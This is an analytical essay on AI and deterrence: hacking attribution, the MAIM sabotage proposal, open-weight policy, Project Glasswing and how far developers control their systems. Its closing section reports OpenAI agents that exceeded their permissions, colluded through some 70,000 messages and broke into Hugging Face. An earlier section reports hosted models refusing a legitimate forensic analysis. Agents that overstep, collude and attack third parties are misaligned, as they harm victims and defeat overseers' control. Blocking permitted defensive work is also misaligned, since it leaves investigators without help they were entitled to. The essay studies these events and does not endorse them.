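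Nuclear-armed states meet these requirements fairly well. Radar and satellites can usually show where a missile came from, and tests and parades give rivals a rough idea of what a state has. Waltz called the result "easy calculations of what one country can do to another" (quoted in Zatsepina, 2026, *Waltzing into uncertainty*), but calculations about AI capabilities are seldom so easy.

### Hacking

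It is often hard to find out who is behind an AI agent that attacks a computer system. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the evidence is split between the victim, who sees the network traffic and the accounts the agent used, and the company that runs the model, whose logs show which customer was responsible. When the company receives an outside complaint, it has no efficient way to find the right session in those logs.

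When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. The companies made the connection only when their investigations came together. OpenAI had logs to search, but a developer has none when an attacker runs a downloaded model on private hardware.

Human hackers are also hard to identify. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes attribution as a matter of degree, from low to high confidence. Analysts often recognise criminal groups and governments because they attack repeatedly and reuse their tools. AI enables newcomers with no such history to attack, and if a model writes fresh code for every attack, analysts will have less to recognise.

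Attribution also gets harder as the number of suspects grows. Suppose the forensic evidence always matches the guilty party and matches each innocent suspect 1% of the time. If all suspects seemed equally likely beforehand, one who matches is 96% likely to be guilty when there are 5 suspects, about 50% likely when there are 100, and 9% likely when there are 1,000. Evidence that would justify retaliation against one of a few states may be far too weak when a thousand people could have made the attack.

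One aggressive holder can also embolden the others. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers, has only uncertain evidence about which of them struck, and doesn't want to hit an innocent party. In the model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack, so the others have less to fear and become more aggressive too. Wolitzky told MIT News that a government whose first instinct was always to retaliate against Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

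An AI model used to retaliate by hacking can easily survive an attack, because its holder can keep copies in several places. Making a rival aware of the capability is harder. A state can parade a missile without making it useless, but if it reveals how it would get into a rival's power grid, the rival can fix the flaw. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, study a defender that can advertise its ability to retaliate but cannot prove it. They find that such signals deter the attacker in some cases, so secrecy weakens this kind of deterrence without ruling it out.

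Governments can also respond with other weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that nobody has taken down the US power grid by hacking. The lack of such an attack is consistent with deterrence, but most states had little reason to attack the grid anyway. If fear did restrain them, they feared American military power, which wide access to AI does not increase.

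Wide access might do more for a small state without nuclear weapons. If it could threaten a stronger neighbour's power stations, it would be in something like the position of Waltz's poor state with ten bombs. But Waltz's argument requires an obvious and lasting threat, and here the neighbour could not tell how much damage to expect and might repair the flaws that an attack would exploit before a war began.

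### Biological and autonomous weapons

A biological attack may go unnoticed for days, and the first cases may look like a natural outbreak. Even when the attack is obvious, finding the culprit can take years. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, but the authorities did not publicly name the scientist they held responsible until 2008. He had died before they could charge him.

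Retaliating with a disease makes little sense, because an infection that spreads between people can come back to the country that released it. Most governments have also signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so any state that has them has to hide them, and they can't deter attackers who don't know they exist. States can threaten to retaliate with other weapons, but only if they can work out who attacked.

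Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious harm with them, perhaps because there is little money in it. The skill required is probably another reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI to lower that barrier. They give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult attacked even though the Japanese police could easily reach its leaders and property.

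Autonomous weapons fit Waltz's argument somewhat better. A state can show off its drones, and thousands of cheap machines spread across a country would be hard to destroy in one attack. But Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is, so a rival might count the drones correctly and still misjudge what they can do.

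It may also be unclear who launched an attack. After drones and missiles hit a Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq in 2019, the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that states may be more willing to fight if machines replace soldiers. The caution Waltz described came from the fear of losing cities, and few leaders would fear losing drones as much.

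### States, criminals and terrorists

Of those with dangerous AI capabilities, states are the easiest to deter, because they have territory, armed forces and trade that others can threaten. But the threat works only against attacks serious enough to justify carrying it out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. It has a great deal to lose, and other governments have repeatedly named it as the thief, but none will go to war over stolen cryptocurrency. If AI makes such attacks easier, states will probably carry out more of them.

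Criminals usually want to stay alive and out of prison to enjoy their money, so punishment can deter them if the police can find and reach them. But many work from countries that will not extradite them. Their victims are often companies or hospitals, which gain little deterrent power from having their own hacking model. American law, for instance, generally forbids victims to hack their attackers in retaliation.

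Some terrorists expect to die or hope to provoke retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to limit what terrorists and small pariah states can do, because threats don't reliably change what they intend to do. They also warn that a hard-to-trace attack could cause a crisis between great powers, since a government might blame its main rival for something a private group did.

Armies and police can punish many private holders of dangerous AI capabilities, but they already had that power before AI spread. A new private holder whom they cannot identify or reach deters nobody and adds a possible attacker.

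### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The best-known proposal for deterrence with AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), aims instead to deter states from building a dominant AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled it could dominate the others, and everyone would be in danger if that state lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have less reason to try.

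Their example of an escalation ladder runs from mild to severe:

1. Espionage against the developers' staff, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

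The proposal relies on AI projects being easy to damage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can now defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They want states to leave their projects exposed, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also recommend putting data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each step of the escalation ladder means, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs consumer services.

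*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, pairs it with limits on access to keep dangerous capabilities from rogue actors. These include tracking AI chips as governments track enriched uranium, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models. The paper also rejects a policy of releasing ever more powerful weights. Limiting access to hacking capabilities is already difficult, because GLM-5.3 made abilities similar to those of the restricted Claude Mythos Preview available to anyone with enough hardware, though chips remain easier to control than files.

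Wide access could also make MAIM less stable. Any rival that thinks a project is too dangerous may attack it, so the most nervous rival determines whether an attack happens. If each rival independently had a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 10% with two rivals and 40% with ten. Better hacking models would let more states act on such a mistake.

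### Objections to MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several critics in September 2025. Iskander Rehman and colleagues had objected that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, because it loses the project either way. David Abecassis had made a similar point.

Even sabotage that works nine times in ten may not deter a state from racing unless it also makes the state lose something it would have kept by stopping. If *V* is the value of winning the race, *s* the chance that sabotage succeeds, and *K* whatever else a sabotaged state loses, then racing is worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *sK* and stopping is worth nothing. When *V* is 100 and *s* is 0.9, racing is worth 10 − 0.9*K*, so a state will race unless *K* is more than about 11.

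Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and that threats against the riskiest methods would push it towards safer ones. A state that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions, which would justify stronger action. These are reasons to think sabotage could slow or redirect a race. But only the threat of war, on the upper steps of the escalation ladder, would deter a state that values winning highly enough.

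Critics also doubt that rivals would see the danger in time. Rehman and colleagues worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold worries about sudden advances that outsiders cannot observe. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems come with any race for superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They most want states to intervene at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Abecassis fears that such a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections say months to years, and that inspections could support earlier limits.

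MAIM did not create the problem of poor information, but a government that has prepared sabotage in advance can act on a false report more quickly. It is also unclear how a rival would interpret the sabotage. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* asks how escalatory a strike on AI infrastructure would be, and whether companies and scientists whose systems support a war would be lawful targets.

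Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and attribution on which nuclear deterrence depends. Hendrycks and Khoja say it needs neither, because sabotage stops a project whoever carries it out. This is a good answer if the only aim is to stop the project, but they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning, and a warning is hard to heed if nobody knows who sent it. A developer might not even notice the sabotage, because training runs can go wrong for ordinary reasons.

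Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate, since their AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one, and that most leading AI companies are planning for one. If they are, MAIM does not yet seem to be deterring the activity it most needs to deter, although its proponents describe it as the default state of affairs.

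Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) has been compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Large data centres are harder to hide than uranium, but the renewed attacks on Iran in 2026 suggest that a saboteur may have to attack repeatedly.

### AI and the nuclear balance

Nuclear-armed states are also adopting AI in their own forces, which could weaken or strengthen existing deterrence between them. The most serious concern is that AI might help one state find another's second-strike force. Drones, and software that combines many kinds of data, might track mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow sea passages might detect submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons this way would have a reason to scatter them early and give local commanders the authority to fire them, which would carry the risks that Narang sees in Pakistan.

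Horowitz describes several other dangers. Software that watches for nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulations, because there is almost no real data. AI might also speed up conventional war so much that leaders feel rushed into nuclear decisions. And people may trust a machine too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was malfunctioning. An officer who was used to a more accurate system might have believed the warning.

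He also gives reasons to doubt that AI will do much harm. A mobile launcher will probably have moved by the time a strike arrives, and an attacker would have to track every launcher at once. Tracking submarines would require a very large number of sensors and better batteries and electronics. Military leaders dislike giving up control of nuclear weapons, and good warning software could detect a launch sooner and give them more time to check it.

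Horowitz concludes that a state confident it could retaliate has little reason to accept unreliable automation, but one that fears a disabling first strike may think the extra speed is worth the risk. He therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate than the United States. He also expects the danger to change over time, because people tend to overrate a new technology, then trust it too little, and only learn what it can do with experience.

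Zatsepina argues that, under current conditions, more AI would not increase stability in the way Waltz thought more nuclear weapons could. Her main reason is that states understand deterrence differently. The Russian term for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" and includes taking active steps in advance. Russian doctrine also calls for keeping enemies unsure of when and how Russia would retaliate, whereas Western governments tend to prefer clearer signals. Software built on one side's assumptions could therefore misclassify the other side's signal as preparation to attack, even when working as intended. She accepts that AI might help leaders understand a crisis, but only with a degree of openness and trust that rivals now lack.

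Both scholars acknowledge that there is little evidence so far. Zatsepina cites an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents playing war games tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons. But the games were simplified, and the study dates from 2024. She explains how AI could cause a misunderstanding, but people already misread each other without it, and nobody knows how much more often AI would make this happen.

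Horowitz's explanation fits American caution better than Russian behaviour. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, yet in 2018 President Putin announced work on an uncrewed underwater weapon, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear warhead. Horowitz suggests that Russia depends more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. That is plausible, but it means a state with a secure arsenal may still take risks with automation.

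Wide access to AI could affect nuclear deterrence even if the nuclear-armed states are careful. Horowitz mentions that third parties, as well as enemies, might hack or deceive warning software. A private group with a capable hacking model might therefore cause a false alarm between two states that were deterring each other.

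## Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more

Wide access to AI adds little to deterrence by punishment, because many of the people who gain access are hard to identify and have little to lose. Most current arguments that open models make the world safer rely instead on deterrence by denial. If defenders have the same tools as attackers, they can find and fix their own weaknesses first, and an attack will fail whoever launches it. Whether this works depends on the offence-defence balance, which may differ between hacking and biological weapons.

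### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The letter had 25 signatories that day (Fortune, 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed even though they mostly sell closed models, while Anthropic did not sign (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

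Much of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. Its security argument is that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. It also argues that open models let many separate teams look for flaws and fix them. The signatories add that closed models are not safe by default, because intruders can breach them and outsiders cannot detect some of their failures. They accept that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response.

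The letter's main precedent is open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. The comparison works well for ordinary programs that defenders check with an AI model, because maintainers can fix the code and users can install the fix. It works less well for faults in the model itself. Outsiders can find these more easily if the weights are public, but nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

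Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good when their weights are open. He also saw no security benefit in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where he expects attacks to take much less time to prepare than defences.

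Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, in China as well as the United States. He argues that testing should establish whether open models carry extra risk. Tests can measure what a model would let an attacker do, but they are a poor guide to how quickly hospitals and water companies would use it to protect themselves.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect its business from cheaper competitors. Many of the letter's signatories also have money at stake, because they sell the chips or hosting that open models run on.

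### From a flaw to an installed fix

Software is the most favourable case for denial, because a fix can be copied as cheaply as a model can. Getting the fix to the people who need it takes several steps:

1. Someone finds a flaw, checks that it is real and reports it to whoever maintains the software.
2. The maintainer writes a patch, which is a correction to the code, and releases it.
3. Users install the patch.

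Users stay exposed to a software flaw until they install the patch. Releasing a patch can even increase the danger for those who are slow to update, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's usual compromise, in which people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to update.

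Suppose a defender finds a flaw on day 0, the maintainer releases a patch on day 30 and a hospital installs it on day 90. If attackers would not have found the flaw until day 120, the hospital is safe. If a better model lets them find it on day 40, the hospital is exposed for 50 days, even though the defender found the flaw first. A model that only finds flaws speeds up both sides' searches but does not shorten the 90 days between discovery and installation. To help defenders more than attackers, it also has to help maintainers write patches or get users to install them sooner.

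The legal scholar Peter Swire has argued that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises his reasoning, which is that software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and that knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them. An army, by contrast, would learn little from outsiders by publishing the location of its land mines. His argument depends on programmers having time to respond.

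### When better tools favour the defender

Scholars have often described the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio may change as both sides spend more. Better tools for finding flaws have much the same effect as more spending, because they let each side find more flaws for the same effort.

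In their model, a piece of software has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, and neither search affects the other. A flaw that both have found is no use to the attacker, because the defender will fix it. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10 at random, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls back to 9 if each finds 90. Better tools mostly help the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but they help the defender once it can find nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where a large enough defending army leaves no gaps in its line, but think it is unlikely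 to hold for missile defence.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, which favours the defender, since real software changes all the time. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. This favours the attacker, because people who search with similar AI models may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would help defenders.

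A more serious problem here is that the model treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose instead that users install fixes in time for only a fraction *f* of the flaws the defender finds. The attacker can then use *A* × (1 − *f* × *D*/*N*) flaws. The table shows the result for software with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if all fixes are in time | If 80% are in time | If 40% are in time |
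|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 80 | 16 | 29 | 54 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

Better tools still favour the defender eventually when 80% of fixes arrive in time, though later and less completely. If fewer than half do, better tools keep helping the attacker until both sides have found every flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the related objection that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence.

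Defenders have an advantage because they share what they find, whereas criminals tend to keep their discoveries to themselves. A patch protects everyone who installs it, whoever found the flaw, so the letter's point about many teams finding flaws is a good reason to expect wide access to raise *D*. It is a weaker reason to expect a higher *f*, because extra reports may arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them.

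### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which tested how much they could do with a head start. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version.

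Mozilla could move fast because it maintains its own code. Business customers that maintain their own code also did well, using a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, had more trouble. Anthropic reports that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

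Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of flaws found in open-source software on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes an earlier version, which showed that 1,596 flaws had been reported to maintainers by 22 May and that 97 of those had patches. By 2 November, the model and related models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Anthropic and its partners had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had patched 629.

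Between those dates, the reported total grew by about 21 a day and the patched total by about 3. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports already waiting. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken and maintainers will decide that some flaws are not worth fixing. But only 12% of the reported flaws had been patched, and Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed. One of the flaws, in an encryption library called wolfSSL, would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library's maintainers have patched it, but billions of devices use wolfSSL, and many of their owners may never install the update.

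Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has followed the project critically since it began. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, while the dashboard shows 629. Anthropic's published explanations do not account for the difference. Garrity also tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also be a sign of success, since attackers have less use for a flaw once users have fixed it. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws in any case.

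Report quality matters because every false alarm takes up a maintainer's time. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. Claude also overrates the severity of its findings. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, compared with 51.3% for maintainers (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine still to assess.

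Anthropic has since tried to get round its shortage of reviewers. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their code and check the results themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers get findings sooner this way but have to do more of the work. Money may help more than the scanner. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes $12.5 million in grants from AI and cloud companies to help open-source maintainers sort reports and fix flaws.

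### Criminals and defenders in 2026

Attackers have been using AI too. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, collects several cases that AI companies reported between May and July. Google described criminals who were preparing a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw, and had high confidence that they had used AI to develop an exploit for it. Anthropic documented growing use of its models to write malware and steal passwords. OpenAI shut down a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams.

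Most of the documented cases involved closed models, but the evidence comes largely from companies monitoring their own customers, and nobody similarly monitors people who run downloaded models at home. Criminals might prefer closed models because they are more capable and easier to use, but these cases are a poor basis for comparing misuse of open and closed models.

Cheap attacks also make denial a weaker deterrent. Suppose a real attack cost $168, as a typical successful one did on AISI's simulated network, and would bring in $100,000 if it succeeded. Leaving aside the risk of arrest, it would be worth trying if its chance of success were more than about 0.17%. Defences that stopped 99% of such attacks would prevent nearly all the harm, but criminals would still have a reason to keep attacking, so defenders would have to keep paying for those defences.

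The best example of an open model helping a defender comes from Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and first tried closed models over the internet. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

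Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model installed and checked before they need it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

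Hugging Face writes that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Developers of closed models can make exceptions for people they have vetted, and Anthropic already had a programme that lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. But vetting does little for someone who has not applied before an emergency, and it does not solve the problem of sending passwords to another company. The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from models they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence for releasing the newest models immediately, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job despite being months behind the best closed models in hacking.

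### Why biology is different

A software patch can reach millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine against a new virus has to go through trials and manufacture before each person can be given a dose. Amodei fears that capable models could help people quickly turn widely available materials into a virus that causes a pandemic, while defences would take years even in the best case. He compares the defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

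Giving defenders better AI may not close this gap. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very good model for predicting protein structures might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

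Denial can still work. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and masks and disease monitoring can help against a new virus. Unlike a hacker, who can copy someone else's attack program, a would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may fail for lack of any of them.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test how far AI can replace that skill. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, with the filters that block dangerous biological requests switched off.

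The participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use. They could try the tasks as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.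 The AI group also tended to get further in tasks they did not finish.

This was less than people had expected from written tests. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had judged that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

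The models in the trial are well over a year old. Later ones probably make fewer mistakes about DNA sequences and materials, which would remove one of the main obstacles the AI group faced. They may help less with manual skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, although participants could already photograph their work and ask for advice. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from a model that is good at design. Even a modest increase in the chance of success adds risk if wide access leads many more people to try.

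### Using a delay to prepare

Helen Toner, an American AI policy researcher, agrees that AI could help terrorists cause mass harm but doubts that governments can keep such capabilities scarce for long. Her article *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to the limits on access that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed alongside MAIM. She points out that although the cost of training the best model keeps rising, the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. Something that needed one of the world's largest computing clusters can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

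Controls on advanced chips can therefore limit who builds the most powerful models, but they are less useful for keeping a fixed ability, such as hacking a power grid, from everyone else. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants but eventually end up watching anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

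Toner instead proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For hacking, they could put the best models' abilities into widely used security software and train the people who run power stations and water systems. For biology, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and build the capacity to make vaccines quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that society can reduce the harm from a capability even after it has spread.

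She would lengthen the buffer by having developers delay the open release of new capabilities and by improving forecasts so that defenders can start earlier. She supports limited delays but objects to trying to prevent spread indefinitely. But she admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

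Project Glasswing is the clearest trial of this idea so far. It gave selected defenders about five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities widely available. Garrity reports that in early September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 26,153 candidate flaws in open-source software and 421 patched flaws. Many of the candidates were minor or mistaken, and the figures exclude what partners such as Mozilla fixed in their own products. The delay was probably long enough for well-staffed companies with the model but too short for many volunteer projects.

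The restriction may also have held back attackers less than it appeared to. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic accepts that public models could already find many flaws, but says they were worse at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into working attacks. If so, attackers could have been searching for flaws all along, and the delay mainly kept them from exploiting flaws more easily.

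A delay is long enough if the slowest necessary defence is in place before attackers get the capability. For software, the slowest defence is usually patching by organisations that update late, and a longer delay helps them only if they use the extra time to patch. For a new virus, the slowest defence may be supplying a vaccine, which would take far longer than the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones in hacking. Screening and stockpiles could be ready sooner if governments began work on them before the capability appeared.

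A developer that holds back a model does not control how long the delay lasts, because another developer may release a similar one. If ten developers can build similar models and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing its weights in a given month, there is about a 35% chance that none does so in the first month and about a 0.5% chance that none does so in the first five months. Defenders who plan around one company's promise to wait may therefore have much less time than they expect.

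## How much control AI developers have over their own systems

Withholding a dangerous model gains time only if nobody steals its weights, and it prevents harm only if the model does none while its developer tests it. Governments have faced similar problems with nuclear weapons since the 1940s, so a nuclear command is a useful standard for judging an AI developer.

### What a developer shares with a nuclear command

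A nuclear command has to decide who may order a launch, how to make the weapons useless without that order, where to keep them, and whether officers may ever fire without asking. AI developers face roughly similar versions of all four decisions.

| Nuclear command | AI developer | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation: a launch order from the leadership | Account rules, and instructions that set out what a model may do | A model can exceed its instructions without anyone telling it to |
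| Locks: codes without which a weapon will not fire | Filters on requests, training to refuse, and sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) | An agent can search for a way out of a sandbox, and anyone with the weights can undo the training |
| Custody: guarded storage for warheads | Security of the weights | A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place |
| Delegation: permission, given in advance, to fire without a further order | Agents that carry out long tasks without approval for each step | A developer may have thousands of agents at work at once |

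Nuclear locks only have to stop people, because a badly designed bomb may go off by accident but will not try to get round its own lock. Nuclear command therefore mostly involves controlling how weapons are used, while an AI developer must also control how the system itself behaves. Copying makes this harder, because a fault introduced in training is present in every copy of the model, whereas the officers at Malmstrom could tamper only with their own missiles.

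An AI developer can stop a test without exposing a country to attack, though it loses time and money. A government has less freedom to be cautious, because making its weapons harder to fire may leave it unable to retaliate (the always/never problem).

### Authority given in advance

In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised American forces to use nuclear weapons in predefined circumstances if there was no time for the president to decide. Feaver and Geers report in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's. The arrangement cost far less than communications that could survive a nuclear war.

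The main danger is that a commander who may fire without a further order must have everything needed to issue a valid launch order, and so could make an unauthorised launch look authorised to the crews below. It is also hard to write good instructions for a war that nobody has seen. A plan in force in 1968 provided for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could respond to one country alone and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

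Feaver and Geers ask whether the commanders of cyber forces should have similar authority. Computer attacks also come quickly and by surprise, and few political leaders understand the technology. But victims often don't know who is attacking them, and cyber attacks do much less damage than nuclear war, so there is less reason to accept the risk. They conclude that any advance authority should mainly cover defence, because a defender can block malicious code without knowing who sent it. Feaver and Geers expect software to make some of these decisions, since the damage may be done before an officer can react.

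Their chapter appeared in 2017, before companies had AI agents that could plan and carry out an attack. A developer now delegates some authority whenever it starts an agent. Eisenhower wrote parts of his instructions himself and wanted the few commanders concerned to understand them the same way. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for a set of hacking tests, and more than a thousand of them went well beyond what the company had allowed.

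### The Hugging Face break-in

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, jointly investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

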